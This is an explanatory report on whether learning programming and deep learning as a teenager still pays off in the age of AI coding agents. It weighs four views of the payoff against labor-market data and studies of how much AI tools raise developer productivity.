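# Does learning deep learning in one's teens still pay off now that AI writes code?

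## What a teenager learns and how it used to pay

Programming means writing instructions that a computer can carry out. Deep learning means building and training neural networks with many layers, the method behind today's AI systems. Many people learn to program in their teens and some go on to deep learning. For years, an early start led to some of the best-paid jobs open to new graduates. Stack Overflow (2021), a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed its users in May 2021, a month before the first preview of the AI coding tool GitHub Copilot. Of the 83,243 who gave the age at which they first wrote code, 53 percent said they were between 11 and 17, and another 15 percent said they were younger. These respondents had stuck with programming, so the figures don't cover teenagers who learned to program and then did something else.

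Since then, AI tools have taken over much of the code that beginners used to write, and firms hire fewer beginners. How this affects the value of an early start depends a good deal on what the teenager has learned, because "knowing how to code" covers several skills of very different difficulty.

### Three layers of skill

The most basic layer is routine programming, which means writing code to a clear specification, with little choice about what to build or how the parts fit together. For example, someone else decides that a website needs a sign-up form that rejects malformed email addresses, and the routine programmer writes the form. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, an entry in the US government's handbook of occupations, describes roughly this job, in which programmers turn software developers' designs into instructions a computer can follow. Developers work out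 what users need and design the system, and writing code is not their main responsibility, according to the Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. About 121,000 Americans worked as programmers in 2024, against 1.7 million developers in 2025, so few people did only routine programming. More often, it was the part of a developer's job given to the newest hires.

A motivated fifteen-year-old can learn to do a lot of routine programming. In the US, 93,217 students took the 2025 Advanced Placement exam in Computer Science A, which tests Java at about the level of a first university course. According to the College Board's *Past AP Computer Science A Score Distributions*, 67 percent of them scored 3 or higher out of 5. Such a student usually lacks practice working in a very large codebase that dozens of other people are changing at the same time.

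The next layer is applying existing models. The programmer takes a neural network that someone else has trained, feeds it new data and checks whether the answers are good. To sort photographs of plants by species, for example, a programmer can take a network that already recognizes everyday objects and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training briefly on a few thousand labeled plant photographs. The code is short, and the harder part is judging the data and the results, such as noticing that the same plant appears in both the training and test pictures. Penn Engineering, at the University of Pennsylvania, runs a summer course called *Artificial Intelligence* in which strong high school students build custom AIs. It requires neither programming experience nor precalculus. A keen fifteen-year-old who already programs can probably reach useful competence within months.

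Training and researching models takes mathematics. A network is a long chain of multiplications involving adjustable numbers called weights, and linear algebra is the math for working with those numbers in bulk. Probability matters because many networks output probabilities, and training gives them a penalty, called the loss, for assigning the right answer a low one. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step finds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a little way downhill.

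new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and the loss is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on toward 3, where the loss is zero. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and the backpropagation algorithm finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. Researchers also run experiments, in which they change a single thing, retrain, and repeat the run several times, because two runs of the same design can differ by luck alone.

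Some teenagers do reach this level. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for high school students, expects contestants to understand the theory of gradient descent, backpropagation and attention (the central mechanism in modern language models) and to use them in code (IOAI, 2025). Contestants should also know when to use Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, but they don't have to analyze how it works. Mohammad Haddadnia, who coaches the American team, wrote for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) about teaching his students graph neural networks and vision transformers, which many undergraduates never study.

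But the group is tiny. IOAI (2025) announced 310 contestants from 63 countries and territories for its Beijing contest. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 330 submissions from around the world when it opened a track for high school projects, spotlighted 21 and gave awards to four (NeurIPS, 2024). A more typical motivated fifteen-year-old can follow a tutorial, train a small network on a public dataset and explain roughly why it works. Research jobs are much further off, since computer and information research scientists in the US typically need a master's degree.

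### From hobby to senior job

The usual route began with hobby projects at school and continued with a degree in computer science or a related field. About 80 percent of the professional developers who answered Stack Overflow's survey had completed some form of higher education. Many of the rest relied on a public portfolio of finished projects to show employers. An early start rarely let anyone skip the degree. It was more likely to help them get an internship, because a student who had been programming for five years had work to show at nineteen.

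Internships matter because employers use them as long job interviews. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) surveys American employers, and its *Intern Conversion Rate Hits Highest Mark in Five Years* (2026) reports that 63.1 percent of interns from 2024–25 became full-time hires. That figure covers all fields, not just software, and leaves out students who never got an internship. The graduate then took a junior job, fixing bugs and building small features under supervision. Over the following years the work shifted toward deciding what to build and reviewing what others had built, which is most of what a senior engineer does.

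This route led to well-paid work, and still does. American software developers earned a median of $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 90 percent of them earned more than $82,460. The median for all occupations was $50,980. The $85,000 gap overstates what the skill itself adds, since most developers hold degrees and would probably have earned more than the overall median in another line of work.

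Firms paid beginners even though a new programmer may, for the first months, take up more of a senior colleague's time than he or she saves. A deeper problem, identified by the economist Gary Becker, is that if training is general, meaning useful at any employer, a rival can hire the worker away after the first firm has paid for it. According to *Beyond Becker* (1999), a survey of theories of training, firms never pay for general training in a perfectly competitive labor market, but they do in imperfect ones. If changing jobs is costly, for example, a firm can keep some of the gain from training a worker.

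Another part of the explanation is that juniors did useful work while they learned. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts. The associate learns on the job and accepts less pay than the work is worth, which covers the cost of the training before a rival can hire them away. In Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Garicano's co-author Luis Rayo describes the same bargain between a master and an apprentice who has no money for lessons. Beginning programmers paid for their training in the same way, by doing routine work such as fixing bugs and building small features.

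### Three generations of coding tools

So it matters which parts of the work AI tools took over, and when. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) treats software production as a chain. Programmers write lines of code in files and bundle related changes into a commit, a saved step with a short description. One or more commits make up a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code, which colleagues review before merging. Pull requests add up to projects, and projects to releases, the versions that users receive. Each generation of AI tools reached further along the chain.

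| Generation | Rough start | What the tool does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | June 2022 | Suggests the next lines as the programmer types | Accepting or rejecting the suggestions, and everything after that |
| Interactive agents | Early 2025 | Edit several files, run tests and fix errors while the programmer watches | Describing the task, approving changes, preparing the pull request |
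| Autonomous agents | May 2025 | Take a whole task and return a pull request | Choosing the task, reviewing the result, deciding what to release |

The dates mark wide availability. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, put the first widely used tool that could carry out a task by itself, Devin, in March 2024. Chatbots fit awkwardly into the scheme. ChatGPT, from November 2022, could explain an error or draft a function, but the programmer still had to paste the code in and run it. For Quispe and Xu the real break lies there, between tools that propose text and tools that operate the computer. Progress across that break was fast. On a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, the best model of late 2023 solved 1.96 percent, and by May 2025 the best solved over 70 percent. (The later score comes from a set of tasks that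 people had checked by hand, so the comparison is loose.)

GitHub's autonomous agent, introduced on May 19, 2025, does roughly the work that fills a junior programmer's week. A developer assigns it an item from the project's list of known problems, as they would assign it to a colleague. The agent then finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and submits a pull request for review.

Agents also weaken the advantage of knowing a particular programming language. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that in the month they first used the agent Claude Code, they worked in 2.5 more languages than their previous average of 0.9. Some of them may have started using the agent because they were about to begin a project in an unfamiliar language, so it may not have caused the whole increase. The developers had not learned those languages, but they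 could now deliver work in them if they could say precisely what they wanted and tell whether they had got it.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model how AI can both weaken and strengthen the training bargain. It weakens the bargain because a beginner who can do only what AI does for almost nothing has no valuable work to offer in return for training. It strengthens the bargain if fully trained workers produce more with AI than they did without it. The model compares the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI. If the first is more than e (about 2.72) times the second, training juniors is sure to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. At a lower ratio, such as 2, the bargain might or might not survive. A firm would have to track both outputs to know its ratio, which could change with every new AI model.

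### The four parts of the payoff

The payoff of a skill is the extra lifetime earnings a person can expect from learning it, minus the cost of learning it. It has four parts. The first is the chance of getting a job that uses the skill, allowing for people who lose interest as well as people whom nobody hires. The second is the yearly pay gain over what the same person would otherwise have earned. A teenager who is good at mathematics might otherwise go into civil engineering or finance, so the gain can be much smaller than a programmer's salary suggests. The third is how long the gain lasts before the skill becomes too common, or machines become too good at it, for anyone to pay extra. The fourth is the cost of learning, which is mostly time because so much material is free online, though that time has other uses, some of which also pay.

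The payoff is roughly the chance of getting a job times the yearly gain times the number of years, minus the cost. A large drop in one of the first three need not wipe out the payoff. If the chance of a job falls by a fifth and nothing else changes, lifetime gains before costs also fall by a fifth.

A payoff that has declined is smaller than it was but still worth the effort. Saying that it has collapsed should mean something stronger, that for a typical learner it is now about zero or negative and the hours would have been better spent on something else. A payoff that has moved now comes from a different skill. For example, routine programming might earn little while training models, or checking what agents produce, earns as much as programming once did. More than one of these can be true at once, since the payoff could collapse for a teenager who stops at routine programming and hold up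 for a classmate who goes on to the mathematics.

### The time lag

Someone who is fifteen in 2026 will look for a first job in about 2029 if they go straight to work from school, or in about 2033 if they take a four-year degree first. Today's evidence is about earlier cohorts, such as the workers aged 22 to 25 in the Stanford payroll research that McKinsey Quarterly cites. Those workers were fifteen between about 2015 and 2019. They learned to program before AI coding tools existed, and many were looking for first jobs just as the tools arrived.

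By 2033 firms may have redesigned junior jobs around agents, or stopped offering them. The number of competitors may change too. Entries for the AP exam rose by half between 2021 and 2024, then fell 5 percent in 2025, though one year's dip is weak evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10 percent more software developer jobs in 2035 than in 2025, but expects computer programmer jobs to shrink by 6 percent between 2024 and 2034, partly because of AI. Neither projection separates junior jobs from senior ones, which is the distinction that matters most to a fifteen-year-old. Today's fifteen-year-old is three to seven years from starting work, and coding tools went from Copilot's first preview to autonomous agents in just under four.

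## Four views of what has happened to the payoff

Public argument over whether programming is still worth learning mixes claims about this year's job market with claims about the 2030s. Most of it involves four positions: the payoff has collapsed, the job market slump is mostly cyclical, the payoff has moved to harder skills, or any payoff will be short-lived because AI is learning to do deep learning work too. Many people hold more than one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, argued for parts of three of them between January and May 2026.

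### The payoff has collapsed

The case for collapse starts from how an early start used to turn into money.

1. Learning to program at fifteen earns nothing by itself. The teenager cashes it in years later, through an internship and a junior job.
2. In that job a beginner mostly sells codified knowledge, meaning knowledge that somebody has written down, such as the syntax of a language or the usual cause of a common error.
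3. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from written text and supply this knowledge for almost nothing.
4. Firms therefore stop paying beginners for it, and the head start loses its buyer.

The point about codified knowledge comes from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who said in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (August 2026) that what the models learn from has "a lot of overlap with entry-level people". Senior engineers rely more on tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down, such as which part of an old billing system breaks when someone changes it. Payroll records fit this account. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age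 in less exposed ones. It found that employment in the exposed group was about 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the other group.

Losing the junior job may also mean losing the senior salary later, because beginners pick up the tacit knowledge they need by doing junior work. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed students, recent graduates and senior engineers in South Korea. They describe seniors giving small bug fixes and routine implementation to AI instead of to juniors. They recruited a small group through their own contacts, and none of the students and graduates had started work yet, so the interviews make the process plausible but don't show how common it is.

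Several company heads have gone further than the economists. At Davos on January 20, 2026, Amodei guessed that AI models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do, according to Windows Central's *Engineers don’t write code anymore*. A month later he said on a podcast that coding is "going away first" and advised students to look at careers centered on people (NE Herald, *Anthropic CEO urges youth to choose people-focused careers*). Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, publicly told developers to start considering alternatives, according to a software engineer's blog post (Turkovic, 2026). The creator of Claude Code predicted that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026, according to *It’s going to be painful for a lot of people* (Munis, 2026).

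That last prediction has failed or will fail within weeks, since firms still advertise for and hire many software engineers. The period Amodei gave ends in January 2027. Agents have come much closer to what he described, but total employment of software developers has grown since 2023, so even very capable agents have not yet eliminated the profession.

The fourth step in the argument is the weakest, because firms that pay less for codified knowledge may still pay something. A 19 percent fall in the chance of a job, with pay unchanged, would be a decline but far from a collapse. The two best-known people behind the argument don't claim that a collapse has happened. Brynjolfsson told NPR that AI is "not the whole story", and Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, accepted that AI is probably not displacing jobs right now. His forecast, first made in 2025, was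 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. So the collapse view is strongest as a prediction for about 2030, when today's fifteen-year-olds will start looking for work.

### The slump is mostly cyclical

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who runs the online school DeepLearning.AI, thinks the talk of an AI job apocalypse is irresponsible. His May letter, *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market* (Ng, 2026), attributes the layoffs to overhiring during the pandemic, when low interest rates and government stimulus made money cheap. Ng argues that executives would rather credit AI for the cuts than admit a hiring mistake, because crediting AI makes them look smart. He thinks AI companies also benefit from this story, since software that replaces a $100,000 employee can sell for far more than ordinary software.

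High interest rates hurt beginners more than anyone else because the profit from hiring a beginner comes years later. Suppose a firm expects a new hire to bring in $100,000 of profit five years from now. If the firm can borrow at 1 percent, that profit is worth about $95,000 today. At 6 percent it is worth about $75,000. Higher rates barely reduce the value of a senior engineer who earns the firm money this year. In a May report on the graduate job market, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise listed borrowing costs and unpredictable federal policy among the reasons employers had become warier of people who need training.

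The timing is the best support for the argument. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The decline therefore began in the spring of 2022, shortly after the US Federal Reserve began raising rates, and ChatGPT can't have started it. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, added in the same report that the firms spending most on AI are hiring more than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were replacing their staff.

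Neither economist blames interest rates, though. Deming suspects remote work, because beginners are harder to train from afar and a remote employer can hire experienced people from anywhere in the country. The cause matters a lot to a teenager, because an interest-rate slump should be over well before a fifteen-year-old finishes school, whereas a slump due to remote work will last as long as firms let people work from home. Ng holds the strictly cyclical view most clearly, but he has a financial stake, since his company sells courses to people who want to work in AI.

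The main objection to the over-hiring story comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who point out that the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers kept widening through mid-2026, well after rates peaked. They also concede that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that their data can't establish how much of it AI caused. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Shrinidhi Rao of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. She sees "definitely some truth" in the over-hiring story, but thinks the slump is too large and reaches too many occupations outside software for over-hiring to explain it all.

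### The payoff has moved

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that when a machine takes over part of a job, the effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes. If it takes the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises. If it takes the difficult tasks, more people can do what is left, and pay falls. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of American clerk over the computer era. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. The number of accounting clerks fell, and their wages rose by 39 percent. Software took over tracking and price calculations from inventory clerks and left them counting and stocking, so their numbers grew and their wages fell.

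On the hopeful view, programming is changing as accounting clerks' work did. Agents would take over the routine code, and people who can design a system or spot an agent's mistakes would become more valuable. According to Lichtenberg, Rao said in December 2026 that in the age of AI "the bar is going up", and that more people will need the rigorous quantitative skills a computer science education provides. The study Rao worked on found that a shrinking share of developer job ads is open to near-beginners, while a growing share asks for ten years' experience. A higher bar could favor an early start, because someone who begins at fifteen has about seven years of practice by the end of a degree, compared with four for someone who begins at eighteen.

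Fewer, better-paid programmers would still mean a smaller chance of a job, so the optimists also need demand for software to grow. Lerner (2026), a Python trainer, accepts in his November post *Do programmers have a future in the age of AI?* that AI is shrinking software teams, but he expects the world to need more programmers. An Irish Times advice column for school leavers from the same month, *Given AI, should students avoid studying computer science?* (2026), also expects more software to exist. It warns that code from "vibe coding", in which people accept AI's output without studying it, is not safe enough to release. Amodei himself made a version of the demand argument in a May interview covered by Fortune (2026). He cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it. If AI does 90 percent of a job, people do the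 remaining 10 percent, and each can get through about ten times as much work. But he weakened the argument by adding that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did.

Carson Gross, who teaches computer science at Montana State University, argues that young learners would have to write code themselves to benefit. In his essay *Yes, and* (February 2026), he tells students that AI can do their programming assignments but that they must not let it, because people who never write code don't learn to read it. He rejects the popular comparison with compilers, the programs that translate a high-level language into machine instructions. Programmers can predict fairly well what a compiler will produce from a given line, but nobody can predict what a language model will produce from a given request, so somebody has to read the result.

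Ng's advice points to a different skill. In *Learn the Language of Software* (2025), he wrote that telling people not to learn programming would go down as "some of the worst career advice ever given", and his 2026 letter predicts many more jobs for AI engineers. *AI Skills Are Redefining What Makes a Great Developer* (Ng, 2025) describes these engineers as people who build applications with AI. This is the middle layer of skill, applying existing models. A teenager can learn it quickly, but so can other people, which makes it less scarce. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that computer science enrollment is falling while students in other subjects want to learn some of the field. If half of all graduates can connect a model to a database, being able to do it won't add much to their pay.

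The most awkward objection comes from people who accept the same theory. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), an analysis of job advertisements that draws on Autor and Thompson's work, puts software developers among the "democratised" occupations, those in which AI takes over the more expert tasks. That would put developers in the same position as inventory clerks, and their pay should lag. Autor and Thompson partly answer this objection by remarking that basic coding is a chore for a senior engineer but specialized expertise for a junior one. The same tool can then free the senior for harder work and take over the only skill the junior had to sell. So the payoff may well have moved to senior work, but a teenager has to become senior to get it, and the beginner jobs that used to provide the necessary experience are in short supply.

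### Any payoff will be short-lived

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that learning to train neural networks will protect a teenager from automation for long. In his May essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved.

Clark argues that progress in AI comes mostly from engineering. Occasionally somebody has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But most progress comes from making part of a working system bigger, finding out what breaks, fixing it and repeating. Much of the remaining work is running variations on earlier experiments. AI systems already write the code, launch the runs and check the results. By the spring of 2026, small language models fine-tuned by AI systems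 improved about half as much as those fine-tuned by expert researchers. Clark concluded that AI may already be able to automate nearly all of AI engineering. He was less sure about research, because he thought AI could not yet produce radically new ideas. That reservation is weaker than it was in May, because AI systems have since proved several famous mathematical conjectures.

Ng and Clark nearly contradict each other. Ng expects a boom in AI engineering jobs, while Clark thinks AI engineering is the part that machines are taking over first. Ng is referring to building applications and Clark to building the models, but an AI that could train a model would probably also be able to put one to use.

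Amodei's essay adds a reason to doubt that people can live off whatever AI does badly. New machines normally leave gaps where workers can earn a living, but AI companies look for each model's weak spots and train the next one to remove them, often within months. The tacit knowledge that protects senior engineers may be one of these gaps. Autor and Thompson note that modern AI can learn from examples without being given explicit rules, much as people acquire tacit knowledge. Their essay describes one future in which new kinds of expertise keep appearing and another in which machines strip human expertise of its economic value.

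Economists outside the AI companies take the possibility seriously. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), released on July 13, warns of an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. It says AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and more than 200 economists signed it, according to Fortune (2026). Ten years from now is 2036, three years after today's fifteen-year-old would finish a four-year degree. Clark's date comes before that person could take a first job straight from school.

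These are forecasts, and the most specific ones come from two founders of a company that stands to gain if investors believe them. Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, firms may still pay people for some work while computing power is scarce, because they may use AI only where it is most valuable. Amodei argues that this protection weakens once AI is thousands of times more productive, because dealing with a human would then cost more than the human adds. If the payoff lasts only five years, the salary could still justify many evenings of study as a teenager, provided the learner gets hired before that period ends.

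### Which views can be true together

The four views conflict less than they seem to, because they bear on different parts of the payoff.

| View | Chance of a job | Yearly pay gain | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Very low for beginners | Small, because AI sets the price | Irrelevant, since there is little to lose |
| Cyclical | Low now, recovers later | Much as before | Much as before |
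| Moved | Low for routine programmers, better for people with deeper skills | Larger for those who clear the bar | As long as the bar stays beyond AI |
| Short-lived | Could be good for now | Could be good for now | A few years |

A cyclical slump and a moving payoff can coexist. Firms can be recovering from over-hiring while AI raises the standard for new hires, and Ng makes both claims in his May letter. The payoff could also be healthy today and still be short-lived. Amodei believes roughly that, as he thinks AI is probably not displacing jobs yet but would bet strongly against the labor market adjusting as it has before. Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum disagree about why young graduates are struggling now, but all three signed the July statement.

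The payoff could have collapsed for some people and moved for others, but it can't have done both for the typical learner. The collapse and cycle views conflict most sharply, because they give different causes for the same fall in junior jobs. Both could be partly right, and then it matters how much of the fall each cause accounts for.

### Five questions that divide them

1. **How much do AI tools raise programmers' output, and whose?** If the gains are small, AI can hardly have emptied the junior jobs, and the cyclical view looks better. If they are large and go mainly to experienced people, the payoff has moved. Large gains for novices could help them, by making them worth hiring, or make their skill too common to pay for.
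2. **What caused the fall in junior hiring?** Interest rates and over-hiring would make it temporary. Remote work would make it last without any help from AI. If AI is the main cause, it will probably deepen as the tools improve.
3. **What has happened to pay?** In a collapse, beginners' pay should fall toward the cost of the tools. If the bar has risen, the gap between senior and junior pay should widen. If AI has made programming easier to do, more people should enter and pay should lag for nearly everyone.
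4. **Do employers pay more for deep learning skills, and will they pay newcomers?** A premium that goes only to people with doctorates or years of experience would do little for someone who learned to train networks at school.
5. **How long does a skill learned at fifteen keep its value?** The answer depends partly on how soon AI does deep learning work unaided, and partly on whether early practice builds something more general, such as the habit of checking results, that still has value after the particular skill has lost its price.

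## How much AI tools raise programmers' output

Estimates of how AI changes a programmer's output range from a 19 percent slowdown to nearly three times as much work. They differ mostly because the studies covered tools from different years and measured different things, from lines of code to finished software. For someone who regularly uses coding agents in 2026, the best guess is a gain of roughly a fifth to a third in finished work, though this is uncertain. The amount of code they produce increases by far more.

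### What "20 to 40 percent" counts

People arguing about AI and programming often cite an output gain of 20 to 40 percent. This range loosely summarizes studies that count working programmers' weekly commits or pull requests. Pull requests are a convenient measure because firms log them automatically and their typical size within a firm changes slowly.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known figure, that using GitHub Copilot raised developers' completed pull requests by 26 percent. It analyzes randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. Each company gave one group access to Copilot and made the others wait. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot only did autocomplete, so they don't measure how agents affect output.

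The 26 percent estimate is imprecise. Its standard error, which indicates how far chance could have pushed the result, is 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. One reason is that programmers complete few pull requests, fewer than one a week on average at Microsoft, and have many weeks with none. Another is that many people ignored the offer. Only 8.5 percent of the chosen group at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on actual users. For example, if the offer persuades 40 percent of a group to use the tool and the whole group's output rises by 10 percent, the users' output must have risen by about 25 percent. This scaling also multiplies any error in the 10 percent by 2.5.

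Even within these trials, the measured gain depends on what the researchers count. Commits rose by 14 percent, which chance alone could explain, and developers compiled their code 38 percent more often.

Laboratory experiments have found larger gains. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which programmers with AI built a very basic web server in 56 percent less time. That result is a poor guide to everyday programming, partly because the model's training data probably included many basic web servers.

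The best evidence on agents from inside a company comes from Microsoft's rollout in early 2026 of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers run by typing commands. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimated that early adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent) than they would have without the agents. The gain showed no clear sign of fading over the four months they observed. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete and chat, so the 24 percent comes on top of whatever those had added.

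Nobody assigned these agents at random, so the estimate depends on predicting what the adopters would have done without them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues based the prediction on engineers who never used either agent. As a check, they reran the analysis as if the rollout had started in October 2025, and it correctly showed no gain. This makes it less likely that the adopters' output was already growing faster than other engineers', but it doesn't rule out a coincidence, such as a big product launch in early 2026 that kept the adopters unusually busy. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and owns GitHub.

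They also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15 percent more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 percent more when they used it on five or more days. The gain from full use is probably less than 50 percent, because a week full of straightforward coding gives an engineer more reason to use the agent and also more to merge.

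A merged pull request shows that somebody accepted a change, but it is weak evidence of how much the change was worth. Becker and colleagues point out that AI could raise the number of pull requests without raising productivity, if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. On public projects, the person who accepts a change is often the person who wrote it. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests, most of them from people who used Claude models on GitHub, and found that the person who wrote the change also merged it 95 percent of the time, usually without anyone else's approval.

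In June 2026 a US government order cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on a model that scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua's main finding is that the share of their pull requests merged within a week barely moved. That share had been about 93 percent before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had almost no room to raise it, which weakens the finding. Hua also estimated that people merged 2 percent more pull requests per week after switching to newer models, with an interval from 5 percent fewer to 10 percent more, which leaves room for a modest benefit. At Microsoft, where colleagues review one another's code, a merge is better evidence than in Hua's data that the work was good enough to keep.

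### When researchers timed the work

METR, a research group that tests the abilities of AI systems, avoided the counting problem by timing developers on tasks defined in advance. In its first trial, Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list real tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which of the 246 tasks they could use AI for. Because the developers described each task before this choice, they could not inflate the result by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

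The developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Beforehand they expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

The setting was a hard one for AI. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The tools dated from February to June 2025, and fewer than half of the developers had previously used the main one, a code editor called Cursor. The 19 percent slowdown is out of date for today's agents. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed, by about 39 percentage points, is more durable evidence and a good reason to be careful with surveys.

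In one such survey, published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. METR suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In results published in February (METR 2026), the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both intervals include zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones. Taking 18 percent less time means getting about 22 percent more done per hour, which is close to the figures from companies but comes from only ten people.

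METR doesn't trust these numbers, because by then too many people were unwilling to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a marked increase in developers who refused to join for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from joining. Among participants, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

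Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the others. AI would then save 5 hours out of 20, or 25 percent. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial includes only seven tasks, and the saving falls to 2 hours out of 14, or about 14 percent. Refusals also lower the estimate, because the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse.

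It is hard to say how much the trial missed. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten a great deal, compared with 6 percent overall. The difference supports METR's explanation, since developers would have been most tempted to hold back those tasks. But a 12 percent saving is modest, so the missing tasks would have had to benefit much more for the true average to be large.

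Timing tasks has also become harder. Some developers now start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait, so their hours on a single task no longer mean much.

### From lines of code to released software

The largest recorded gains are in the earliest stages of software production. A study of the three generations of tools, published in May by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because some developers from the same year were probably using AI without leaving any trace of it. After 21 to 30 weeks, the increases in weekly output, in percent, were as follows.

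| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | no estimate | 30 |

Press accounts usually quote the combined effect of several generations of tools, which leads to unfair comparisons. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, compares 180 percent more coding activity with 30 percent more releases. Both numbers are in the paper, but the 180 percent covers all three generations of tools. The 30 percent covers only two, because autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves and the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases. It is fairer to compare one generation at a time. Developers who took up interactive agents,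 for example, wrote about eight times as much code as before and published 20 percent more releases.

The sums also don't describe any actual group of developers, because they add the gains of people who took up autocomplete in 2022 to those of people who took up agents in 2025.

The averages also give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 percent, yet together they produce only 11 percent more. The least active developers gained the most, so the averages overstate the rise in total output. The figure for releases is even less reliable, because most developers publish none, which leaves a small sample, and because the gain varies a lot between tools. Releases rose by 29 percent among people who took up Claude Code, but barely at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent.

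People also tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by running the same analysis on Docker, a tool for packaging software that has nothing to do with AI. Developers who adopted it were still making 23 percent more commits months later. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so the researchers treat it as an upper limit on the bias from the timing of adoption. Subtracting all of it would still leave interactive agents with a large effect on commits. Nobody has shown that the much smaller effect on releases would hold up as well after the same subtraction.

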